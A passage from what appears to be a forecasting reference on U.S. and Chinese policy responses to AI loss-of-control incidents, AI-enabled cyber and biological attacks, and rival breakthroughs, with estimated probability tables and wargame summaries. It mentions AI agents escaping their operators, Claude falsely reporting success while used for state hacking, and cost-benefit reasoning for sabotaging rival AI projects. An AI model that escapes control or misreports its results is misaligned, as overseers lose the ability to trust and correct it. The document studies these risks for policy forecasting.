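Harm at home makes the danger believable and gives officials less reason to blame China, but they can fix most of the faults without any other country's consent, as after Three Mile Island. The ratio for export controls is still close to 1, because politicians sometimes use a shock to justify a plan they already had. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the American invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, though Iraq had little to do with them.

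Harm abroad gives both governments a reason to act, and they can do so through the new dialogue. Chinese doubts about whether the blackout was an accident make this less likely. Washington might also delay new controls while it needed Beijing's patience.

If China hid a loss-of-control incident and Americans found out, they would see it as a sign of China's strength and bad faith. They would also learn about the danger, but they would have little reason to believe a Chinese promise.

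For a written limit after harm abroad, the odds are 0.031 × 4 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 0.14, a probability of 12 per cent. The ranges below come from dividing and multiplying the final odds by 1.5 for export controls, and by 2 for written limits because their base rate is less reliable. The joint step has no useful base rate, so its ranges are based on judgement alone.

| Version | Racing: export control | Talks: joint step | Talks: written limit |
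|---|---|---|---|
| Contained | 45–65% | 5–20% | 2–6% |
| Harm at home | 40–60% | 15–35% | 2–8% |
| Harm abroad | 40–60% | 60–80% | 7–22% |
| Concealed | 70–85% | 20–40% | 1–4% |

The figures for export controls are nearly the same in the first three rows because most such controls have had little to do with accidents. The figures for written limits are low in every row. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear. A terrible incident could prove him wrong, but probably not within six months.

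After harm in China, most of the racing would show up in Beijing's actions rather than in an American export rule. Beijing might bar American models, reimpose its controls on minerals or start a crash programme. A reasonable estimate of the chance of at least one such step within 180 days is 35 to 55 per cent, and a joint step could easily occur in the same period.

### What to watch in the first week

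The week should start when the public learns of the incident, since the operator may notice it late. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times.

The forecast for talks would change most if the responsible government admitted what had happened. If Beijing stopped hiding the escape within the week and handed over logs that outside investigators accepted, the chance of a joint step might rise from 20–40 per cent to 50–70 per cent, and the chance of a written limit from 1–4 per cent to about 4–16 per cent. The chance of an American export control would fall only to about 60–80 per cent, because the logs would also confirm what Chinese AI agents can do.

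Forecasters should also find out whether the agents are still running, and where. They should raise their estimate of the chance of a joint step after harm abroad by perhaps 10 percentage points if the agents are active on both countries' networks on day seven, and lower it by about as much if engineers stopped them on day two.

Further attacks before anyone has established the cause would make a hostile response more likely. The RAND players said uncertainty about additional attacks would push them towards more aggressive measures. A second blackout on day four, with China still under suspicion, might raise the forecast probability of export controls by 10 percentage points.

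After an incident causes harm at home, the most useful news for a forecaster might be other companies' test results. If a Chinese developer or a second American one finds the same fault in its own agents, the incident can no longer be explained as a defect in one model. The odds of a written limit should then roughly double, but the probability would still be below 15 per cent.

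## Forecasting the response to an AI-enabled attack

In an AI-enabled attack, somebody deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, whereas a loss-of-control incident may happen without anyone wanting harm. Officials will want to stop or punish the attacker, so the forecast depends mostly on who that is.

Suppose the agents in the imagined blackout were following human orders and cut power only in American cities. If the orders came from Chinese military hackers, the attack would make racing more likely.

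If a criminal gang or terrorist group used a Chinese company's open-weight model to carry out an attack, American officials could blame the group, the company or both. The same attack could therefore lead to a joint investigation with Chinese police, new export controls or both.

If the gang had rented access to an American company's model, the US government could question the company and perhaps pass a law without China's help. The most likely result would then be new domestic rules, which count as neither racing nor talks.

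### Chinese hackers with an American model

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each operation. The hackers got into only a small number of their targets, and Claude sometimes falsely reported success. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for anyone to check its account.

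Washington mostly eased pressure on China after the attack, although a forecaster who knew only that a rival state had attacked with AI would probably have predicted racing. On 8 December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. The Financial Times reported the same month that, to protect the trade truce, his administration had halted plans for sanctions over a much larger Chinese intrusion, into American telephone networks. A House committee questioned an Anthropic employee at a hearing, but no government seems to have formally endorsed Anthropic's attribution or punished anyone for the campaign. In the 180 days after the disclosure, the United States brought in no new chip controls, and the two governments held no official session on AI.

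Several things may explain this. The spying did no damage that the public could see, and governments expect one another to spy. The accusation came from a company rather than an intelligence agency, and the truce was only two weeks old. Forecasters should therefore raise the probability of racing much less when a rival state is blamed for quiet espionage than when it is blamed for a blackout.

### Iranian hackers and the claim about Chinese models

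A year later, on 11 October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigerators and freezers at about 700 shops and food businesses in France, and at least 15 fires broke out. According to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, France did not publicly blame a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until 9 November. It then summoned the Iranian ambassador and threatened further EU sanctions. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) adds that France wants international arrest warrants for three Iranians, and that nobody had yet assigned blame for similar attacks in ten other countries.

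Iran denies that it was behind the cyberattacks on fridges targeting France. Some governments prefer not to accuse anyone. Officials suspect Iran of causing similar failures at shops on American military bases in the summer, but the Pentagon hasn't confirmed that those were cyberattacks, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026).

Treasury Secretary Bessent first linked the French attack to China on 12 November, when he spoke at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. "That was a Chinese model," he said, and he called Iranians using a Chinese model "probably the worst of all worlds" (The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*). Frudd (2026), in The Epoch Times, quotes him as telling CNBC on 20 November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, and that the best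 defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

This argument makes misuse a reason to race. Bessent holds that Chinese models are dangerous because they lack guardrails, the limits that make a model refuse harmful requests. Foreign models, most of them Chinese, are spreading, so the United States needs better models to defend itself and must stay ahead. The argument applies even if China attacked no one and didn't know about the attack.

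Part of the argument is sound, since nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and defenders need good tools. But an American lead wouldn't take the model away from the Iranians. The company behind many of the damaged refrigerators said several were obsolete or ran outdated software, so replacing them might have helped more.

Bessent's general claim is wrong. The spies Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, and in October 2024 OpenAI blocked accounts of Iranian hackers who had used ChatGPT to learn about industrial equipment. A July white paper by the Paris Peace Forum (2026) also describes criminals and state-linked groups trying to use both open-weight models and proprietary ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

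His claim about France has not yet been independently substantiated, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026), and he didn't name the model, as Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026) notes. The French agencies linked the attack to Iran through the hackers' digital infrastructure, the pattern of their earlier intrusions and traces of Farsi, none of which shows whether the hackers used an AI model. Security specialists told Reuters that the attack looked easy, so the hackers might not have needed AI.

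Bessent may have seen intelligence that he can't publish, but later public reports don't support his claim. The Israeli news site Ynet, in *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים* (2026), relays reports that the Iranian group has built AI into the systems it uses for attacks, and that researchers found possible links to servers running Claude. Nobody has shown that Claude was used in the attacks. AI could still have saved the hackers time. Researchers at Claroty, an Israeli security company, used it to reproduce in 28 minutes about six months of research on industrial cooling systems.

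In the state newspaper Global Times, Yin (2026) also objects that Bessent gave no public technical evidence, and presents the accusation as part of a wider effort to contain Chinese technology (*US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI*). The French attack gave Bessent an example to support a belief he already held. In July, after complaining about Chinese AI, he said the United States could sanction foreign developers for copying American models (MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model ‘Theft’*). On 8 September he said, "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

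It is harder to show that his claim changed policy. The Commerce Department issued its chip rule four days after the Heritage speech, but officials had long been arguing about it. The claim didn't stop the Shenzhen understanding either, and it counts only as rhetoric on the racing ladder.

In these two cases, Anthropic blamed Chinese hackers who had used an American model, and Bessent blamed a model he said was Chinese when the hackers were Iranian. Two accusations from different people are weak evidence, but a forecaster should expect Washington to emphasize whichever part of an attack is Chinese, whether that is the hackers or the model.

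### What officials did in exercises

RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila developed an exercise on criminal misuse of a domestic AI model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had backed, to launch many cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor appeared with an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards.

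Acting against FlowGPT's developer meant admitting that the government had failed and turning against a national asset. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, because they had no independent way to test the model. They still had some power over the company, which they did not have with the open-weight model.

In all three countries, the officials discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They needed international cooperation, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one.

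These results are weak evidence about how Washington or Beijing would respond, since the players represented European governments. But they make it plausible that officials would spend the first weeks after criminal misuse of AI in domestic arguments, and that talks with a rival would stall over intelligence sharing even if neither side was hostile.

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises covered the biological case. Shenk and colleagues gave officials, analysts and specialists a scenario in which a virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better disease surveillance and early warning. They also proposed monitoring the spread of such weapons and doing more intelligence work.

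The players' advice depended partly on whether they thought restricting AI models would be more useful than pursuing particular threat actors. Rival states could agree to restrict models, but one state's list of threat actors might well include the other. The main findings concern what the United States should be able to do for itself and don't include cooperation with rivals. The players didn't necessarily reject cooperation, and disease surveillance works better when other countries share their data. But this omission contrasts with the Robot Insurgency games, where all four groups called cooperation with China vital.

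### Terrorism and disease as common enemies

An optimist could object that terrorism and disease have brought rivals together before. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered every state to cut off money to terrorists. Relations between Washington and Beijing, which had been poor since an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided that April, improved in the autumn. In 2004 the Council also required states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958, and both superpowers supported it until the disease was eradicated.

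Because these are good precedents, the estimates below put the chance of talks higher after a terrorist attack than after an attack by a rival. But smallpox was a natural disease and the hijackers of 2001 had no connection with Beijing, whereas a terrorist who uses an AI model will probably use one built by an American or Chinese company. Cooperation against smallpox also did not end the rivalry, since the Soviet Union was secretly developing the virus as a weapon during the eradication campaign.

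Some American specialists already regard disease as part of the contest with China. Sobolik (2025), in *Pathogen as Policy*, a paper on defence against Chinese biological warfare, recalls how Washington depended on China for masks and gloves during the COVID-19 pandemic. The reading list for a biosecurity workshop at CGSR (2026), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, includes an article on whether China will force a rethink of biological warfare. The list also includes a recommendation to concentrate on a few capable and motivated states.

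Proposals aimed at China would therefore be ready when a biological attack happened. Preparations for talks are weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. NTI (2025), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers such institutions neither capable nor agile enough to manage the risks that AI adds.

### Iraq and the wrong target

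The American response to 11 September also shows that an attack can strengthen people who want to act against someone other than the attacker. Al-Qaeda, whose leaders were in Afghanistan, killed almost 3,000 people that day. The United States attacked Afghanistan within a month. In March 2003 it invaded Iraq, which had played no part in the attacks.

A group of American conservatives had argued since the late 1990s for removing Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. Before the September 11 attacks, they were one faction among several in the Bush administration, and the president had campaigned for a "humble" foreign policy. After the attacks, many frightened officials accepted the group's argument that a hostile state might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. The public hadn't been demanding an invasion before the administration began arguing for one. Inspectors later found none of the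 weapons stockpiles the administration had warned about.

The biological case has an even closer parallel in the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in autumn 2001. Some officials and journalists suspected Iraq, and Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the letters when he argued against Iraq at the UN in February 2003. The FBI eventually concluded that an American army scientist had sent them. The Hoover Institution (2025) warns that a state could even fake an attack, with no virus at all, and that the hoax could serve as a pretext for sanctions or military action.

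We can't estimate from the Iraq War alone how often attacks lead to misdirected responses. Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons and can cut off rare earths, so a misdirected American response against it would more likely be an export rule than an invasion. An attack could also strengthen people who want limits on all advanced AI, because they could point to a terrorist's misuse of one model, just as those who want to race could.

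Before any attack, a forecaster can list the measures that powerful people already want and consider which of these they could present as a response to one. The invasion of Iraq came 18 months after the September 11 attacks, too late for a 180-day forecasting question but within the range of a two-year one.

### Estimates for a cyber and a biological version

The ranges below are this reference's own untested estimates. They cover the same three outcomes within 180 days as the estimates for a loss-of-control incident, with one change to the definitions. A joint step here means a meeting or message, confirmed by both governments, to help catch the attackers or prevent another attack. In the cyber version, the attackers cut off power to millions of Americans for a day. In the biological version, they use AI to design a pathogen and start an epidemic that reaches both the United States and China.

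The base rates are again 55 per cent for an export control and 3 per cent for a written limit. The second column is the product of the ratios for message, attribution and readiness.

| Attacker | Change in odds: control / limit | Racing: export control | Talks: joint step | Talks: written limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber version** | | | | |
| Chinese state | 3 / 0.3 | 70–85% | 10–25% | 0.5–2% |
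| Criminals or terrorists, Chinese open model | 1.75 / 1.5 | 60–75% | 35–55% | 2–8% |
| Criminals or terrorists, American model | 1 / 1.5 | 45–65% | 20–40% | 2–8% |
| Still unknown after a month | 1.25 / 0.75 | 50–70% | 15–30% | 1–4% |
| **Biological version** | | | | |
| Chinese state | 4 / 0.3 | 75–90% | 10–25% | 0.5–2% |
| Criminals or terrorists, Chinese open model | 2 / 4 | 60–80% | 50–70% | 6–20% |
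| Criminals or terrorists, American model | 1.25 / 4 | 50–70% | 50–70% | 6–20% |
| Still unknown after a month | 1.5 / 1 | 55–75% | 45–65% | 2–6% |

For example, after a biological attack using a Chinese open model, the odds of a written limit are multiplied by 5 because both countries are in danger, by 1 for attribution, and by 0.8 because the treaty institutions are weak. The combined ratio of 4 raises the odds from 0.031 to 0.12, a probability of 11 per cent. The ranges use the same margins as for a loss-of-control incident.

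In the cyber version, changing only the attacker raises the middle estimate of the chance of an export control from 55 to 79 per cent. The chance of a joint step varies even more, but it remains above zero after an attack by the Chinese state because governments close to war have reasons to talk.

The United States and China are fairly likely to take a joint step after a biological attack, even if nobody knows who did it. In March 2020, Trump and Xi promised on a call to work together against COVID-19, while their governments were already arguing about its origin. A written limit would be much harder to agree on. The two governments might accept a narrow promise to stop companies from releasing models that help people make pathogens, but much of the burden would fall on Chinese developers of open-weight models.

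Many biological attacks would stay in the "unknown" row for weeks or longer. CGSR reports that specialists at the Livermore workshop widely expected attackers to use biological weapons covertly, which makes prompt detection and attribution central to any defence.

The most useful early news would be for someone other than the accuser to confirm who ran the model. If investigators whom both governments trust find that a criminal gang used a Chinese open model to carry out the cyberattack, the chance of a joint step should rise from 15–30 to 35–55 per cent. If they find that a Chinese intelligence service was directing the gang, the forecast in the first row applies instead.

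Evidence about the model itself should count for less. If an official says the model was Chinese but doesn't name it or publish evidence, the forecast for export controls should rise by no more than two or three percentage points. Independent proof that the model was Chinese might raise it by five to ten points, and proof that the model was American would lower it by about as much.

If Beijing arrests suspects or hands over records from a Chinese company in the first week, the chance of a joint step might rise by 15 percentage points. If it refuses to discuss the attack that week, the chance might fall by 10. If the same attackers also blacked out Chinese cities, the odds of a written limit would roughly double, bringing its probability to about 4–16 per cent for an attack that used a Chinese open model.

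After a biological attack, forecasters should first check whether scientists in both countries agree that somebody designed the pathogen. If the scientists don't agree, each government can endorse whichever explanation suits it, and forecasters should lower the chance of a written limit back to about 3 per cent, however many people are ill.

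## Forecasting the response to a rival's breakthrough

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has built agents that could cause a blackout, but it keeps them under full control. The agents have harmed nobody, so there is no culprit to find and Beijing has nothing to apologise for. But officials in Washington, who had believed China was a year behind, now think it is ahead.

A rival's breakthrough is a rival-capability event with almost no shared harm. In the payoff game, such news makes restraint look riskier, and Washington's responses to Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 broadly fit that. A forecast should therefore start by expecting a race. It also has to cover the possibility that a government that doubts it can catch up may try to stop its rival through threats or sabotage, which matters much less after an accident or a crime.

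### Shown, discovered or suspected

Washington could learn of the agents in three ways. The laboratory might demonstrate them publicly, American spies might discover them, or analysts might only suspect that the agents exist, perhaps because a company has bought far more chips than its published models need.

In the early history of the atomic bomb, states responded to breakthroughs that a rival had displayed, that they had detected, and that they only suspected. The United States revealed its bomb by destroying Hiroshima in August 1945, and two weeks later Stalin turned the small Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, and the following January President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The American atomic bomb project had grown largely out of a suspicion that Germany was building one.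 Germany had given up hope of a wartime bomb by 1942, but the American project continued even after investigators learned this in late 1944.

All three cases led to racing. But they are famous, they all involve the same weapon, and two come from the Second World War, so we can't tell from them how often a breakthrough leads to racing.

How the news arrives affects talks more than racing. After a public demonstration, outsiders can test the claims, and a president can raise the subject with Xi without revealing intelligence sources. If spies discovered the breakthrough, raising it might show Beijing where its secrets are leaking, but officials could still fund a crash programme or tighten export controls and give some other reason. A suspicion is harder to act on because agencies will disagree about it, but it can last for years. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, warns in Perry World House's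 *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a long period of ambiguity before AGI would raise the risk of miscalculation. A secret discovery may also leak to the press, and the forecaster would then be dealing with a public breakthrough and a president who has to explain why he kept quiet.

### Certainty, the size of the lead and the time left

The more a rival can do with a lead before others catch up, the more the lead frightens officials. A six-month lead in chatbots is a commercial problem, but six months in which only China can break into every American network would be a military one. If an American laboratory can match that capability within weeks, spending more and tightening controls will look sufficient. If it needs two years and officials think the lead will be decisive within one, ordinary racing is too slow.

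A little arithmetic shows how these things interact when a government considers sabotage. Call c the chance that the breakthrough is real, w the chance that sabotage would stop it, L the loss if the rival goes ahead, and K the cost of an attack, including retaliation. On average, sabotage is worth attempting if

> c × w × L > K

Suppose L is 100 and K is 30. In the first month officials are 65 per cent sure that the agents exist, and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working (w). The left side is 32.5, which is more than K, so they attack. If they wait until the third month for better evidence, they may be 90 per cent sure, but by then the laboratory has improved its defences and copied the agents to other sites, and w has fallen to 30 per cent. The left side is then 27, which is less than K, so they don't attack. A government that expects this has a reason to act early on worse evidence.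 But a smaller lead, or a quick way to catch up, reduces L. If L is 50, the left side is less than K in both months.

The numbers are invented, and few cabinets would do this calculation. But the pressure to act before the evidence is available appeared in one of RAND's exercises.

### Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise

RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario six times. The players advised the president after intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold that it considered AGI, and asked for direct government support. (Girven, in summarising the scenario, writes that China "announces" its programme, which would make it a public event and not an intelligence finding.)

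The players often advocated investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and some looked for ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge for itself whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were believable. Their worries about China conflicted with their worries about safety, and Predd and colleagues report that they also disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. They also took more seriously options that would help American AI but make the relationship with China less stable.

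Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times in 2025, starts with China already ahead. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the game. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior officials played the president's top security advisers. They learned that China had a system called LING MAO, which finds and repairs weaknesses in software. As it came into use, American spies began to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit Taiwan, where a typhoon was approaching, and American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications. The evidence pointed to Beijing but didn't rule out a third party or an AI that had escaped its operators.

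Many players argued for sabotaging LING MAO or for using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it" because they feared a permanent shift in power, which they thought might justify the risk of retaliation. The players had no reliable intelligence on what LING MAO could do or how close American models were to it.

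LING MAO's first effect was defensive. China was repairing its own software, which usually nobody could call aggression, but the repairs threatened the United States because they ended its ability to look inside Chinese systems. A forecaster who asks only whether a breakthrough is a weapon would miss this kind of threat.

The difference between the two exercises fits the arithmetic above. Players mostly looked for ways to speed up when they had a year to go, and turned to sabotage when access was disappearing by the day. But Cyber Surprise also included attacks on the American economy, which would make anyone more aggressive, so time may not be the main reason. In both exercises, the players represented only the American side. Players in Robot Insurgency, an equally alarming scenario, called for cooperation with China after learning that nobody was directing the agents, an assurance the Cyber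 Surprise players never got.

Members of Congress played a related game on 21 July 2026. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The House Committee on Homeland Security says the exercise examined what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Claude Mythos. Afterwards Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, called for "a decisive American lead" and said, "The risks of falling behind are far too great." He might well have said the same without the game. The exercise is also poor evidence about Beijing, because an agent trained on past cyber operations was always likely to hack.

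### Races between states in longer games

Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise each cover a crisis of days or weeks, while the 43 Intelligence Rising games covered years of imagined AI progress. States often reached agreements in these longer games, but players struggled to make them last, and the theft of AI technology made cybersecurity critical. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that races generally began between companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The games' designers have become more worried about this over time.

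That matters for the forecast because it implies that the danger of violence comes from the losing side. The findings still rest largely on the facilitators' memories, although Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) have since published the study in the journal *Futures*.

RAND designed a newer game, Breakwater, around this problem. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the game's questions: when competitors might use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they will take, and what calms or inflames the competition. RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater can't yet provide a probability. The second question is still worth asking of real officials, because those who believe AGI is a decade away will see almost any breakthrough as less urgent.

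### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is the most extreme racing response, but it deserves a separate forecast because it slows the rival down and can start a war. A state may also threaten sabotage as a first move in a negotiation.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known case for such threats in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They assume that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others. Rivals would therefore try to stop any state's bid for sole control, starting with espionage and covert cyberattacks on its training runs and possibly going as far as bombing its data centres. Since every state knows this, none should dare to make such a bid. The three authors call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to deter nuclear war. They believe MAIM already roughly describes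 the world, and that governments should make it more stable, for example by agreeing which provocations would lead to which responses and by building data centres far from cities.

If they're right, a breakthrough could produce a bargain in which the leader slows down or lets others inspect its work to avoid an attack. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the hoped-for result as the United States and China increasing their capabilities together, slowly and safely, under a continuing threat of sabotage.

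RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and a later RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main objections. They argue that the threat isn't credible, since neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Finally, because AI improves a little with every model, they see no obvious threshold at which to attack. Nuclear deterrence has a clear one, since an exploding warhead is hard to mistake for anything else.

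The first objection is stronger against bombing than against covert sabotage, which might need to reach only one project. But covert sabotage may delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. An AI company can keep copies of a trained model in several places, so destroying one building might only anger its owner.

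It is harder to predict whether a rival would notice in time. Large projects are hard to hide because they need enormous amounts of electricity and thousands of people know something about them. But a new training method could produce a leap inside a data centre that spies have watched for years without concern. The spies would have to discover the leap and then convince their government that it was real. Suppose they have a 20 per cent chance of discovering it each month. They would have a 93 per cent chance of finding out before the decisive phase ends if it lasts a year, but a 49 per cent chance if it lasts three months.

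American intelligence has underestimated rivals' progress before. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. In August 1964 American intelligence expected no Chinese nuclear test before the end of the year, but China tested a bomb in October.

The Chinese case is also a reason not to assume that governments will attack. Officials under Kennedy and Johnson spent more than a year considering how to stop China's bomb. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev, who wasn't interested, and in September 1964 Johnson's advisers decided they would rather accept a Chinese test than attack unprovoked. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, and it now has several hundred.

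The forecast from game theory is gloomier. In the simplest version of Root's model, both states end up sabotaging each other, even though mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. However, that version has only one round, and the United States and China expect to deal with each other for decades. Neither is publicly known to have sabotaged the other's AI projects, although successful covert sabotage might look like a software fault.

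Still, the idea has reached the policy debate. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, recommended in August that the government hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also wants the government to discuss AGI with Beijing through diplomatic channels. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in two countries in March 2026, so data centres are no longer off limits in war.

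A government that believes it can survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from this idea in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, and urge the United States to make itself harder to harm, whoever wins the race. In the payoff game, greater resilience would raise S, the value of holding back while the rival races, making restraint easier to choose. It would also reduce L, the loss that could justify sabotage. A forecaster should therefore check how well American power grids and military networks are defended before assuming that officials will panic.

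### When a breakthrough could lead to talks

A breakthrough sometimes makes talks more likely by ending an imbalance. In 1967 President Johnson proposed limits on the strategic arms race, but Soviet leaders had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States and were reluctant to freeze that gap. The talks began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, and led to two agreements in May 1972. If a Chinese laboratory matched the best American models, Beijing might object less to a joint limit on training such models, because the limit would no longer preserve an American lead. Washington would also have less to give up. But the Soviet build-up took years, and it would have counted as racing in a forecast with a 180-day deadline.

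Fear of a surprise attack gives both sides something to talk about even while they compete. Thirteen months after Sputnik, ten countries from the two Cold War blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. They gave up after six weeks, partly because the Western delegations wanted to talk about technical inspection and the Eastern ones about disarmament. Thirty-five states agreed in Stockholm in 1986 to announce large military exercises in advance and accept inspections. The equivalent for AI might be a promise to give notice before connecting powerful agents to military networks. RAND's *Reducing AI Risks* (2025) says that the emergence of AGI could increase the risk of conflict but also create incentives to cooperate.

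The state that is ahead may also want talks, to lock in its advantage. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international system controlled all countries' nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to stop its own work before it had a bomb. Beijing calls this kind of proposal a trap when it comes from Washington, and Americans would probably say the same of a Chinese version.

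A state that is ahead often prefers to use its advantage while it has it. During its missile talks with the Soviet Union, the United States was ahead in fitting one missile with several warheads that could hit different targets, and the 1972 agreements did not limit these warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own a year later. So the best moment for an agreement may be just before the trailing state catches up, when the leading state can see its advantage ending. Officials rarely recognise that moment, and they may realise they have missed it when the rival makes a breakthrough.

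### An American breakthrough, seen from Beijing

An American breakthrough gives Beijing the same choices but different tools. It can restrict mineral exports, direct state money to its laboratories, copy American models or ask for talks, but it can't cut off the supply of advanced chips to the United States. Claude Mythos is the only recent example. In the months after its announcement, Beijing agreed to the AI dialogue and is not known to have started a crash programme.

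This may understate how much Beijing raced, because a government that is behind has good reasons to hide its alarm. In 1946, with his crash programme under way, Stalin told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. A forecaster who had only his public statements would have badly misjudged the Soviet response. For China too, budgets and the movements of scientists are better evidence than speeches.

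The case for MAIM also depends mainly on what Beijing would do. IAPS breaks it into three steps: China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, it would use sabotage to prevent this, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Each step assumes the previous one, so the conclusion is less likely than any step alone. The first is the easiest to accept, given how American politicians talk about winning. As for sabotage, Chinese hackers have already prepared access to critical American infrastructure, according to McCaul, and many data centres depend on the public power grid. But an attack on the grid would injure millions of people. The third step seems the least plausible, because it would require a president to give up superintelligence under threat.

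Beijing would also struggle to tell a private project from a national one. A company that announces a breakthrough may intend to sell it to everybody. If the Pentagon then took over the laboratory and closed it to foreigners, as in the crash programme that opens the blackout story, Chinese officials would probably treat the same model as a weapon.

### Estimates for the different versions

The probabilities below are this reference's own untested estimates for the 180 days after a government learns of the breakthrough or begins to seriously suspect it. The export control and the written limit are defined as before, and their base rates are still 55 and 3 per cent. A joint step must now concern the danger from the new system, so a routine session of the AI dialogue doesn't count.

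"Threat or sabotage" means that the government publicly threatens to disable the rival's AI project, or that Reuters and the Associated Press both report, citing officials, that it has damaged one. No such event is publicly known in the last nine half-years, so Laplace's rule gives 9 per cent per half-year, which should be the upper limit. The Manifold market on attacks and threats over AI implies about 10 per cent per half-year, but it covers every pair of states. For this pair, 3 per cent seems a more reasonable starting point.

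For a Chinese breakthrough, as seen from Washington:

| Version | Change in odds: control / sabotage / limit | Racing: export control | Threat or sabotage | Talks: joint step | Talks: written limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in public | 3 / 1.5 / 0.5 | 70–85% | 2–8% | 15–35% | 1–3% |
| Shown in public, and an American laboratory matches it within two months | 1.5 / 0.5 / 1.5 | 55–75% | 1–3% | 25–45% | 2–8% |
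| Found by intelligence | 2 / 3 / 0.5 | 60–80% | 4–16% | 5–20% | 1–3% |
| Only suspected | 1.25 / 1 / 0.75 | 50–70% | 2–6% | 5–15% | 1–4% |

The ranges for export controls and written limits use the same margins as before, and the ranges for sabotage run from half to twice the estimated odds. The figures for a joint step are again based on judgement alone. Sabotage is most likely after a secret discovery because officials could act before the public knew about the breakthrough. The true chance of an attempt in that row might be twice the figure shown, since many attempts would stay secret for longer than six months.

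If the United States makes the breakthrough, racing by China means a new national programme for advanced AI, a new restriction on exports to the United States or a ban on American models. All of these ranges are based on judgement.

| Version | Racing: new Chinese step | Threat or sabotage | Talks: joint step | Talks: written limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shown in public | 45–65% | 1–4% | 25–45% | 1–4% |
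| Found by intelligence | 40–60% | 3–10% | 5–20% | 1–3% |
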